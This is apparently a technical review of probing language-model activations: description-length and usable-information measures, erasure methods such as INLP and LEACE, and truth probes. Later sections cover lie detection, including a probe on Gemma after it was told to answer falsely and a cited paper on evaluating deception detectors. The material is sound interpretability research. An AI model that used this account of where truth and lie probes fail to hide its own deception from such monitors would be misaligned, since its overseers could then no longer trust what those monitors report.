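Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure ease of extraction by treating the probe as a way to send labels. Alice and Bob both have the activations for a set of words, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If they share a probe that gives the correct label a probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits, so a label predicted with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a label predicted with near certainty takes almost none. Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, however, so the description length is the total number of bits needed to send both the probe and the labels. A probe that fits the labels only by storing thousands of arbitrary facts takes many bits to send, even if its predictions are excellent.

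Voita and Titov calculate the total in two ways. In the variational code, Alice sends the probe's parameters and then the labels. The two of them agree in advance on a distribution α over possible parameter values, and training produces a narrower distribution β. The length is

*L* = KL(β ‖ α) − average over β of Σ log₂ *p*(*yᵢ* | *xᵢ*)

Here KL(β ‖ α) measures how far training moved the parameters from what Alice and Bob had agreed on, and the sum gives the number of bits needed to send the labels. A parameter that can take almost any value without hurting the predictions takes fewer bits to send than one that must be exact. The training method minimises the total and removes hidden units that take more bits to send than they save.

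The online code never sends the parameters. Alice and Bob agree on a type of probe, a training procedure and its random seed, then divide the *n* labels into blocks that end at positions *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on up to *tₛ* = *n*. Alice sends the first block without any predictions, which costs log₂ *K* bits per label when there are *K* possible labels. Both of them train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to send the next one. They then retrain on everything sent so far, and continue until Bob has all the labels:

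*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *pᵢ*(labels *tᵢ* + 1 to *tᵢ*₊₁ | their activations)

The sum runs from *i* = 1 to *S* − 1, and *pᵢ* is the probe trained on the first *tᵢ* labels.

Suppose Alice is sending noun or verb labels for 16 words, in blocks that end at words 4, 8 and 16. The first four labels take one bit each. If the activations separate nouns from verbs clearly, a probe trained on four words might give each correct label in the next block a probability of 0.8, which takes 0.32 bits per label. After eight words the probability might rise to 0.95, or 0.07 bits per label. The total is about 4 + 1.3 + 0.6 = 5.9 bits. If the activations make the distinction harder to find, the probe might still be guessing after four words, at one bit per label, and reach a probability of only 0.6 after eight. The total is then about 4 + 4 + 5.9 = 13.9 bits, not much less than the 16 bits needed without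 a probe. With thousands more examples, both probes might reach the same accuracy, so a researcher who compared only accuracy would miss the difference.

Earlier researchers revealed such differences by using a smaller probe or less training data. Voita and Titov see the variational code as a principled version of using a smaller probe, and the online code as a principled version of using less data.

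### Real and random tags in ELMo

Voita and Titov tested both codes on Hewitt and Liang's real and random tags. The probe had two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table gives its accuracy in percent and the length of the variational code in kilobits.

| ELMo activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Code, real tags | Code, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
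| First layer | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second layer | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the first layer, the probe's accuracy is 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random tags, but the random tags take more than five times as many bits to encode, 470 kilobits against 85. The online code gives a similar result, 515 kilobits against 96. On the word vectors, the probe predicts random tags more accurately than real ones, but the code for the random tags is still about 1.6 times as long.

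The extra bits for random tags describe a larger probe. On the model's first layer, the variational method reduced the probe's two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for random tags. A simple rule was enough to predict the real tags, while the random ones required something closer to a list of words and their tags.

Description length is also less sensitive than accuracy to arbitrary details. The first layer's accuracy was higher than the second's with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and lower with another (97.38% to 97.48%), but its code was shorter with every seed. Across ten probe designs, the variational code for the first layer's real tags stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits. The code for the random tags varied much more, from 468 to 648 kilobits, but it was far longer than the code for the real tags in every design.

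Random tags have long codes because each word's tag is an independent fact. An untrained network is a harder test. Voita and Titov replaced everything above ELMo's word vectors with random weights, using a different tagging dataset. The variational code was 483 kilobits long with the word vectors alone, 273 with the first random layer and 209 with the first trained layer. Training helped, but most of the reduction came from randomly mixing in context. On coreference (deciding whether two phrases refer to the same thing), which second layer did better depended on the code. The variational code was slightly shorter for the random network (54.3 kilobits against 56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained one (55 against 65).

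A description length means little without a comparison, and no particular number of bits shows that a model represents a property. A short code also doesn't identify which property the probe is reading. If every noun in the data names a physical object, the code will be short whether the probe can easily read "is a noun" or "names a physical object". Similarly, the code can be shorter for a human's mistaken answer than for the true one.

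### Usable information

Xu and colleagues leave out the cost of the probe and limit what the probe can compute. They choose a family *V* of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes, and define the remaining uncertainty as the lowest average loss that any member of the family can achieve:

*H_V*(*Y* | *X*) = lowest average of −log *f*[*X*](*Y*) over all *f* in *V*

Usable information is the reduction in loss from seeing *X*:

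*I_V*(*X* → *Y*) = *H_V*(*Y*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *X*)

*H_V*(*Y*) is the lowest loss that the family can achieve without access to *X*. The family must include predictors that ignore *X*, so access to *X* can never raise the lowest achievable loss. Linear probes meet this condition because their weights can all be zero.

In the earlier example, the activations mark nouns with two features of the same sign and verbs with two features of opposite signs, so a multilayer probe can separate nouns from verbs but a linear probe cannot. If all four sign combinations are equally common, the usable information is zero bits for linear probes and one bit for multilayer probes. If *V* contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

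This definition violates the data-processing inequality, which Xu and colleagues regard as an advantage. Decrypting a message increases what an ordinary reader can learn from it, and a neural network can likewise turn pixels or words into features that a simple classifier can use. A layer can therefore hold more usable information about parts of speech than the sentence it came from, so looking for syntax in BERT makes sense again. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses the idea to separate the total information in a representation from the part that a given kind of predictor can use.

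Many probing studies measure something close to this. Hewitt and colleagues show that a linear probe's loss on held-out data estimates the linearly usable information. This estimate is more reliable than an estimate of mutual information. Xu and colleagues prove an upper bound on its error that shrinks as the sample grows and is tighter for simpler families of models.

Usable information doesn't solve the problem of random tags, however. The definition takes the best predictor in the family, however many labels it took to find, and Hewitt and colleagues say explicitly that they are not concerned with how much data a probe needs. Since Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got most of the random tags right, ELMo's activations hold a good deal of linearly usable information about tags that were assigned at random. Description length exposes such cases better, because it increases with each arbitrary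 fact the probe has to learn.

### Subtracting a baseline and conditioning on it

Some of the usable information in a layer may come from something the researcher isn't interested in, such as the identity of the word. Researchers usually correct for this by training one probe on the layer and another on plain word vectors, then subtracting the second score from the first. Hewitt and colleagues describe a case where this fails. Suppose a representation encodes part of speech only for words whose tag depends on context. Such words are rare, so a probe on this representation would score below one on plain word vectors. The difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the information that the word vectors lack.

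Conditional probing, the method they used to compare ELMo's layers, avoids this by giving both probes the baseline *B*. The difference in their scores estimates

*I_V*(*R* → *Y* | *B*) = *H_V*(*Y* | *B*) − *H_V*(*Y* | *B*, *R*)

Conditional probing changed the results more for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve layers above its word vectors, than for ELMo. With baseline subtraction, information about parts of speech appeared to fade in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the information already available from the word vectors fades, while the information that depends on context remains accessible much deeper in the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern across layers for named entities or sentiment.

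The negative gains in Pimentel and colleagues' experiment have a similar explanation. In theory, their gain is also a conditional quantity, because a perfect probe could recover the word from BERT's activations. But they trained one probe on BERT and a separate one on fastText, so the measured gain fell wherever BERT made a word's identity harder to use. Giving the fastText vector to both probes would have removed that disadvantage.

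Conditioning controls only for the information the researcher includes in the baseline. If the baseline *B* consists of word vectors, a probe can still infer the tag from neighbouring words, and conditional probing will attribute the result to the layer.

### Trading accuracy against complexity

Each measure so far gives a single number. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should report accuracy and complexity separately, because optimising either one alone gives absurd results. The most accurate probe shows how well someone can solve the task, an objection that builds on Pimentel's earlier argument. Choosing the simplest probe favours one-hot vectors, because a very simple probe can use little beyond the word's identity, which is all a one-hot vector encodes.

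One method is to train many probes on the same activations and keep those that no other probe beats on both accuracy and simplicity. Plotted by accuracy and complexity, these probes form a curve called the Pareto frontier. If one representation's frontier lies above another's at every level of complexity, the first representation is better by this standard. The area under the frontier, called the hypervolume, summarizes it in one number, but the researcher must first limit the range of complexity.

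For linear probes, *Pareto Probing* measures complexity mainly by the nuclear norm, which measures the size of the probe's weight matrix. For multilayer probes, it shuffles the labels between individual occurrences of words, trains a probe of the same design on the shuffled labels, and records how many training examples the probe can memorise.

On part-of-speech tagging, fastText and one-hot vectors unexpectedly beat BERT at every level of complexity in Basque, Finnish and Turkish when complexity was measured by the nuclear norm. *Pareto Probing* attributes this to the task being easy, since looking up each word's label in a dictionary built from the training data already gets 86% of English parts of speech right. The measure of complexity may have contributed too. The nuclear norm depends on the scale of the activations, because if every activation is doubled, a probe with weights half as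 large makes the same predictions. Training also adjusted the one-hot vectors as well as the probe, but the nuclear norm penalty applied only to the probe's weights.

BERT did much better on a harder task, in which Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues trained a probe to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on. In English, the hypervolume was 0.57 for BERT, 0.40 for fastText and 0.32 for one-hot vectors. BERT also led in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but in Marathi it scored 0.25 and fastText scored 0.27.

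### Choices left to the researcher

All of these measures depend on the researcher's choices. Belinkov notes that description length, for example, still depends on the probe and its dataset as well as on the model.

| Measure | What it estimates | What the researcher must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | What a perfect probe could extract | Nothing in theory; in practice, the probe and the amount of data |
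| Variational description length | Bits for the labels and the probe's parameters | The prior distribution over parameters |
| Online description length | Bits for the labels while the probe is still learning | The training procedure, the blocks and the number of labels |
| Usable information | What the best probe in a family could extract | The family of probes |
| Conditional usable information | What the activations add to a baseline | The family and the baseline |
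| Pareto frontier | The best accuracy at each level of complexity | The measure of complexity, its range and the task |

These choices can change the result. *Pareto Probing* points out that a researcher can favour almost any linear probe through the choice of prior, since the prior determines which parameter values take few bits to send. The number of labelled examples also matters, as Whitney and colleagues show with an artificial task. Each input is a string of *d* bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in certain fixed positions is odd or even. One representation is the raw string, and the other is a single bit that usually equals the label.

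Suppose *d* is 100 and the single bit is wrong 10% of the time. With the single bit, encoding each label takes about 0.47 bits, however many examples the probe has seen. With the raw string, an ideal learner needs 100 bits in total to work out which positions matter, and none after that. The single bit gives the shorter code up to about 210 labels, and the raw string does beyond that. Two researchers, one with 150 labels and the other with 1,500, would therefore correctly rank the two representations in opposite orders.

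Whitney and colleagues propose holding prediction quality fixed instead of dataset size. The researcher decides what loss counts as solving the task, then measures either how many examples a probe needs to reach that loss or how much loss above it the probe accumulates before getting there. This makes the choice of target explicit, and if no representation reaches it, the researcher knows it is too early to rank them.

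Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure how much information a probe can extract after seeing a given number of labels, and report the whole learning curve. This revises Pimentel's earlier position, which they now say makes sense only with unlimited data. Description length grows without limit as the dataset does, but the extractable information levels off at the usable information for the chosen probe, or at the mutual information if the probe can represent the true probabilities. It can also be negative, meaning that the probe predicts worse than a rule that ignores the activations. This happened for BERT and two related models when the probes had few examples of English dependency labels, while fastText helped from early on. With more data, the ranking reversed. They also reject the earlier call for harder tasks, because even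 part-of-speech tagging is hard when labels are scarce.

A learning curve still requires a choice of probe family. Hewitt and colleagues treat the family as a hypothesis about how the network encodes the property, and the reasons for choosing it come from outside the theory of usable information. A linear family tests whether a weighted sum is enough to extract the property. Pimentel and colleagues suggest one reason for choosing simple probes, which is that they may show whether later processing can easily use the information. In a language model, that processing includes the model's own later layers. A researcher who wants to know what those layers could extract should choose probes limited to the kinds of computation a layer can perform, which include weighted sums and almost certainly exclude breaking a cipher.

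## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if a probe shows what information the model's later layers could extract from the activations, it does not show that they do. Information is decodable if a probe can predict it from the activations, and the model uses it if changing it would change the model's output. Decodable information might be enough for a lie detector, since a reliable symptom of lying is useful even if it plays no part in producing the lie. A claim about what the model knows or believes also needs evidence that the model uses the information.

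### Properties that training gave no reason to keep

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on data in which a property could not help with the task, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, in which a network encodes two sentences as vectors and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. They took a standard collection of 392,702 training pairs and selected the 69,652 in which both main verbs are in the past tense. An encoder trained only on these pairs can't use tense to choose its answer, because tense never varies. For comparison, they trained the same kind of encoder on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs. They then froze both encoders and trained probes to tell past tense from present in other sentences. They repeated the experiment with pairs in which every subject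 was singular, and again with pairs in which every object was singular.

The table gives the probes' accuracy in percent for one of the four encoders, which averages the states of a recurrent network. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Property | Word vectors at the start | Property varied in training | Property constant in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | Pretrained | 82.9 | 82.8 |
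| Subject number | Pretrained | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object number | Pretrained | 76.1 | 75.5 |
| Tense | Random | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | Random | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | Random | 63.9 | 63.8 |

With pretrained word vectors, the two columns differed by at most 2.6 points for every encoder. The probes can't have got these scores by memorising word types, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences did not appear in their training sentences. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, since the scores fell sharply when the vectors started out random. Even then, the probes scored above chance and did about as well on encoders trained on only one tense as on the others.

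Ravichander and colleagues also built an artificial task with pairs of "sentences", each a string of the letters *a* and *b*. The first sentence implied the second if both began with the same letter. They inserted a *c* at a random place in half of the strings, where it had no bearing on the answer. A probe could still detect the *c* with accuracy well above chance. The probe's accuracy fell when they made the encoder smaller, although the smaller encoders did the main task just as well. A network with spare capacity seems to keep information that its training doesn't force it to discard. The untrained networks that Zhang and Bowman probed also kept such information.

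Probing cannot show which information a network relies on. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more informative than a positive one, since a network can't use information it doesn't contain. This reasoning holds only if the probe can read everything that the rest of the network can.

### Erasing a property

A more direct test is to remove the property from the model's representations and see whether the output changes. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*, using iterative nullspace projection (INLP).

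Suppose the property is whether a word is a noun or a verb. INLP first trains a linear probe to separate the two. The probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations, which we can write as a vector *w* of length one. INLP then replaces every activation vector *h* with

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

This sets the component of *h* along *w* to zero, so the probe gives every word the same score. Some other direction may still separate nouns from verbs, so INLP trains a new probe on the altered vectors and removes its direction too. It repeats this until a new probe is at most one percentage point more accurate than always guessing the most common label. With more than two labels, each round removes about one direction per label. Elazar and colleagues then passed the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and counted how many words it still predicted correctly.

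Any damage to the vectors might hurt the predictions, whatever information it removes. As a control, Elazar and colleagues removed as many random directions as INLP had. If that did as much harm as INLP, they concluded that there was no evidence that the model used the information. They also checked whether INLP had removed more than they intended, by attaching the correct label to each altered vector as 32 extra numbers and retraining the word-prediction layer. If accuracy recovered, the missing label was enough to account for the damage.

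The table gives their results for BERT's last layer, in percent except for the number of directions. Before any erasure, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly, a high figure because its input included the word it had to predict.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after erasure | After removing random directions | After restoring the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
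| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 73.8 |
| Fine parts of speech | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 92.7 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 97.3 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 | 96.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 | 96.9 |

Erasing information about coarse parts of speech lowered BERT's accuracy by 32 points, while erasing random directions lowered it by less than five. Accuracy fell most on function words. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words from BERT with a mask, as in its training, the erasure cut accuracy on conjunctions from 78% to 4%, but on nouns only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

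A finding that a model doesn't use some information applies only to the layer and task tested. Phrase boundaries are the clearest case of information that is decodable but not used, and even this result holds only for BERT's last layer and visible words. A probe identifies phrase starts with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing the more common label, yet erasing the information made BERT's predictions very slightly better. With masked words, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, and erasing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, slightly more than removing random directions did. Erasure also did more harm in the middle layers, so BERT may use phrase boundaries there and no longer need them in the last layer.

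Across the six properties, probe accuracy was almost unrelated to the damage from erasure (rank correlation about 0.09, *p* = 0.87). This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with only six properties the correlation would have to reach almost 0.9 to be statistically significant. The damage also depends on how many directions INLP removed, which ranged from 22 to 738, and Elazar and colleagues decline to rank the properties by importance for this reason. The phrase boundaries are better evidence, since one clear exception is enough to show that a high probe score doesn't imply use.

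The main weakness of INLP is that it can remove much more than the property it targets, as the result for dependency labels shows. It removed 738 directions from BERT's 768-dimensional vectors. Removing 738 random directions also ruined BERT's predictions, and restoring the labels after INLP did not fully repair them.

### Erasing less

Later methods remove far fewer directions. Mean projection computes the average vector for words with a given tag and the average for all other words, then removes the direction that connects the two. It does this once per tag, so for 12 parts of speech it removes at most 12 directions.

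*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name based on a theorem about averages. If nouns and verbs have the same average vector, any weighted sum gives them the same average score. In that case a linear probe trained with a convex loss, such as cross-entropy, can do no better than to ignore the activations. The converse also holds, so equal averages are exactly what linear erasure requires. LEACE achieves them with

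*r*(*x*) = *x* − *W*⁺*PW*(*x* − *μ*)

where *μ* is the average activation vector. *W* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* keeps only the part that varies with the labels, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. Of all edits of this linear kind that make the averages equal, this one changes the activations least.

The guarantee applies to the loss, not to every measure of a probe's success. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a linear score can still be informative by AUROC when the two classes have equal averages. For example, if three nouns score 1, a fourth scores −3 and every verb scores 0, both averages are zero, but the AUROC is 0.75.

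Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table gives the percentage of words BERT predicted correctly when the words were visible. Accuracy was 94.1% before anything was removed. Each "random" column gives the accuracy after removing as many random directions as the method to its left removes.

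| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Fine parts of speech | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Coarse parts of speech | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

Removing random directions did more harm than INLP for two of the three properties, so by the original rule there was no evidence that the model used them. With the newer methods, removing random directions did almost no harm, and erasing the property always did more. Restoring the labels after using these methods brought accuracy back to between 96% and 97% for every property, whereas after INLP it reached only 87% for dependency labels.

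The new results confirm that BERT uses parts of speech but greatly reduce the estimate of how much. Erasing the coarse tags lowered performance by 32 points in the original experiment, 21 when Dobrzeniecka and colleagues repeated it with INLP, seven with mean projection and four with LEACE. Most of the original loss apparently came from removing other information along with the tags. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not repeat the test on phrase boundaries, because the data were unavailable. But removing other information would make an unused property look used, so it can't explain why erasing phrase boundaries did no harm.

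The choice of removal method also affects where a property seems to matter. In *LEACE*'s layer-by-layer comparison on parts of speech, INLP does the most damage at layer 6 of BERT and LEACE at layer 11. Linear probes read parts of speech best from earlier layers, so the layer where a probe scores highest is not the layer where removing the property does the most damage.

### Correlated properties and spare copies

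Even a precise method erases whatever varies with the labels. In the earlier example, where the nouns all name physical objects, erasing whether a word is a noun also erases whether it names an object, and predictions may suffer because the model was using the information about objects. Restoring the label doesn't show which property the model was using, because a retrained output layer that receives the label "noun" gets that information back too. Restoration is also a lenient test, since the extra information and retraining raise accuracy by three to four points even when nothing has been erased.

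*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) scores an intervention on completeness, which is how fully it removes or changes the intended property, and on selectivity, which here means how well it preserves everything else. It combines the two scores with the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. An intervention that does nothing therefore gets a low overall score, even though it is perfectly selective.

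Incomplete removal leads to the opposite mistake. Many researchers delete only the direction their probe found, and if the output stays the same, they conclude that the model doesn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* uses a vector that contains a label *y* twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*), to show why this inference fails. If the probe reads the first copy, deleting its direction leaves (0, *y*). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the second copy perfectly, and so can the model. In the small sequence models the paper tests, a new probe always recovered the original accuracy.

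More thorough erasure reversed the conclusion, showing that the models had been using the information. The tasks included tracking whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones, and combining a series of permutations. Deleting one direction reduced the models' advantage over chance by at most 4.9%. The paper then removed directions until no linear probe beat chance, or until it had deleted 100 of the 128 dimensions. In nine of ten combinations of task and architecture, this reduced the models' advantage by between 78% and 98%, while deleting random directions reduced it by less than 4%.

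In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), linear probes decoded the constraints of Sudoku and maze puzzles from a network's activations. Deleting the probes' directions changed the network's answers about as little as deleting random directions. The paper reasonably concludes that the probes' directions have no special causal role, but the network might still use the constraints through other directions.

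Copies of the information can also exist elsewhere in the network. When Elazar and colleagues erased coarse parts of speech from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the words visible, probes on later layers scored only six to thirteen points below normal. The later layers had largely rebuilt the information, probably from the surrounding words. One remedy is to erase the property at every layer, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. The procedure runs from the first layer to the last, fitting each erasure to activations already changed by the earlier ones. Scrubbing parts of speech from LLaMA 7B, a language model from Meta, raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while random erasure had no measurable effect. An older erasure method raised the loss to 3.24, so here too a less precise method would have exaggerated the model's reliance on the property.

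All of these methods remove only what a linear probe can read. In one run in *Refit the Probe*, after erasure from a model's last layer, a new linear probe scored 51.4%, close to the 50% expected by chance, but the model still solved the task perfectly well. Its output depends entirely on that layer, so the answer must have survived in a nonlinear form. *LEACE* conjectures that blocking every nonlinear probe without destroying other information requires detailed knowledge of how the data arose.

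If performance drops much more after erasing the chosen directions than after erasing random ones, that is good evidence that the model uses something in the chosen directions, though not necessarily the labeled property. If performance doesn't drop, that is evidence that the model doesn't use the property only if erasure removed it from all the information available to later layers.

### A truth probe on a model told to lie

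In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of test to a truth probe. They gave Google's language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements on topics such as cities and chemical symbols, and told it to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each one. At layer 20, just before the model answered, the probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

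To find out which parts of the activations mattered, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each one's direction lines up with the probe's, and separately by how much a small change in the feature shifts the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, although chance alone would give fewer than one.

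They then deleted groups of features and counted how often the model's answer changed. The model still always answered "True" or "False", so the changes did not come from a general breakdown.

| Deleted from the activations | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features high in both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% |
| 16 features with the most effect on the output by the second ranking | 5.4% |
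| 16 features chosen by how much they contribute to the probe's actual scores | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |

The last row shows that deleting the probe's direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, so the model was using something along that direction, although the paper's title suggests it was not. A common shortcut for explaining a probe did fail. It lists the features closest to the probe's direction and ignores how strongly they are active. Once Tiwari and colleagues took activity into account, the probe identified influential features better than either ranking did.

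It is less clear that the features the model used represent truth. In a test on 800 statements, deleting 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only four the other way, partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements. Accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, whereas it should have risen towards 50% if the model had been using these features to work out the truth and then say the opposite. The features may simply make the model more likely to answer "True". The study also covers only one model and mainly one layer, so it can't show how common either pattern is.

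### When a used representation counts as a belief

A model could use a representation that correlates with truth and still not believe anything. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four come in degrees, and the better a representation meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as a belief.

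Herrmann and Levinstein argue that language models could have beliefs even if they only predict the next token. They say sceptics who deny this confuse a system's goal with how it reaches the goal. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, not for having true beliefs, yet people track the truth in many areas because it helps. A model might likewise track the truth because that helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein treat whether it does as an empirical question and accept that the answer may be no.

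Accuracy means that the representation should mostly be right where the model ought to know the answer, as with "Paris is the capital of France". It is required because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model does well. A model trained on misleading text could have reasonable but false beliefs, but Herrmann and Levinstein still prefer accuracy to reasonableness as a test, because it is hard to say which falsehoods a model should reasonably believe after reading much of the internet. Accuracy alone is too weak, however, because a probe can be accurate on one dataset by detecting something that coincides with truth only there. Herrmann and Levinstein found this in earlier work, when they tested probes that other researchers had trained on statements without negations. On a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once they added statements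 such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

Coherence means that the representation should respect logic and meaning. It should assign the same truth value to "Paris is in France and Proust was French" as to "Proust was French and Paris is in France", and opposite truth values to a statement and its negation. A researcher can test this without knowing the answers. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model with coherent beliefs can't be confident that it is both even and odd. This criterion is also too weak on its own, because many other properties are just as coherent, such as being believed by most people in the West.

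Uniformity means that the same way of reading the representation should work for every subject. A probe that separates true from false statements about where cities are but fails on "seven is larger than two" does not meet this requirement. Herrmann and Levinstein call the requirement pragmatic. A model that stored truth differently for each subject might still track the truth, but nobody could read its beliefs on a question whose answer they didn't already know. A more complicated scheme, such as reading compound statements from later layers, would be acceptable if it worked across subjects.

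To count as used, a representation should guide the model's output as a belief would. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers shift its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood, and the model then recommends the newspaper because it offers some protection, it has reasoned from the altered belief. Similarly, if its representation of "75 is bigger than 50" is shifted towards falsehood, the model should recommend a $75 record player over a $50 one to someone who wants to save money. These tests require much more than a changed answer to a true-or-false question, which is all that Tiwari and colleagues measured. They are also harder to interpret than tests of grammar. A model that represents "people" as singular should follow the word with "is", but what it should do with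 a true belief depends on its goal, since deceiving someone requires true beliefs as much as being honest does.

By these standards, the probe on Gemma did well on accuracy. Its data included negated statements and six subjects, which partly addresses coherence and uniformity, but there is little evidence about whether the model uses what the probe finds. Even a representation that passed every test might hold only for one prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that such changes are hard to distinguish from role-play.

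Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model because they doubt that its behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. A researcher can pay people to bet on what they think is true, but a language model has no use for money. Newer models give less reason for this doubt. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether to test the patient, and whether to accept a bet on the result. They checked whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict its answers to questions they had held back. For the most capable models, this number ranked the answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, but it did much worse for weaker models. So a strong model can behave as if it had one consistent belief about each case. But the method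 infers that belief from the model's answers, so a model that told the same lie in all 16 answers would appear to believe it.

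## Whether truth probes carry over to new statements and new tasks

A truth probe is trained to tell true statements from false ones. If it reads what a model represents as true, it should also work on statements about other subjects, in other wordings and in other tasks. Researchers have tested truth probes this way since 2023, and the results depend heavily on what changes between training and testing.

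### The first truth probes

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. About half were false. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value that belonged to something else, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". They trained a probe with three hidden layers on a language model's activations for these statements, and always tested it on a topic left out of training. At the best layer, the probe's accuracy averaged 71% on OPT-6.7B and 83% on Llama 2 7B. The same kind of probe got 54% on BERT's vectors. OPT itself also got 54% when it was given a few labelled examples and asked to judge the statements.

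The probes were also tested on 245 statements that OPT had written. A probe on layer 28 had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%. Choosing a new threshold on some of these statements raised its accuracy on the rest to 71%. The probe's ranking carried over better than its threshold did, so a drop in accuracy on new data may exaggerate how much worse a probe has become at separating true statements from false ones.

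In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used simpler statements and linear probes on three Llama 2 models. To find out where to probe, they gave a model the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and replaced its activations, one token and layer at a time, with those from the same sentence about Toronto. Replacing the activations at the end of the sentence strongly affected whether the model called the statement true, so they trained their probes there. Their preferred probe uses the average activations of true statements minus the average for false ones as its direction, which requires no training algorithm.

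On the two larger models, probes trained on number comparisons, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", correctly classified more than 95% of statements about Spanish translations. The two sets share almost no vocabulary, so the probes must have learned something more general than facts about numbers.

Marks and Tegmark also tested whether the model used the direction, by adding it to the activations of false translations and measuring how far the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved towards its usual preference for true statements. With directions from statements about cities and their negations, the difference of averages moved the 13B model's preference 85% of the way and logistic regression moved it 33%, although the two probes classified the translations about equally well. This is much stronger evidence of use than the changed answers in Gemma. But a direction that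 separated likely words from unlikely ones, taken from text unrelated to facts, moved the preference 70% of the way. True translations are also much more likely text than false ones, so this experiment can't show whether the model was using truth or likelihood.

### How many labels a linear probe can fit

In 1965, the information theorist Thomas Cover counted how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can reproduce. For *n* points in *d* dimensions and two labels, the number is

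2 × [C(*n* − 1, 0) + C(*n* − 1, 1) + … + C(*n* − 1, *d*)]

where C(*n* − 1, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* items from *n* − 1. The formula assumes that the points are in general position, which in a plane means that no three lie on one line. Three points in a plane give 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, which is every possible labelling. Four points give 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 out of 16. If the four points form a square, the two missing labellings are those that give opposite corners the same label.

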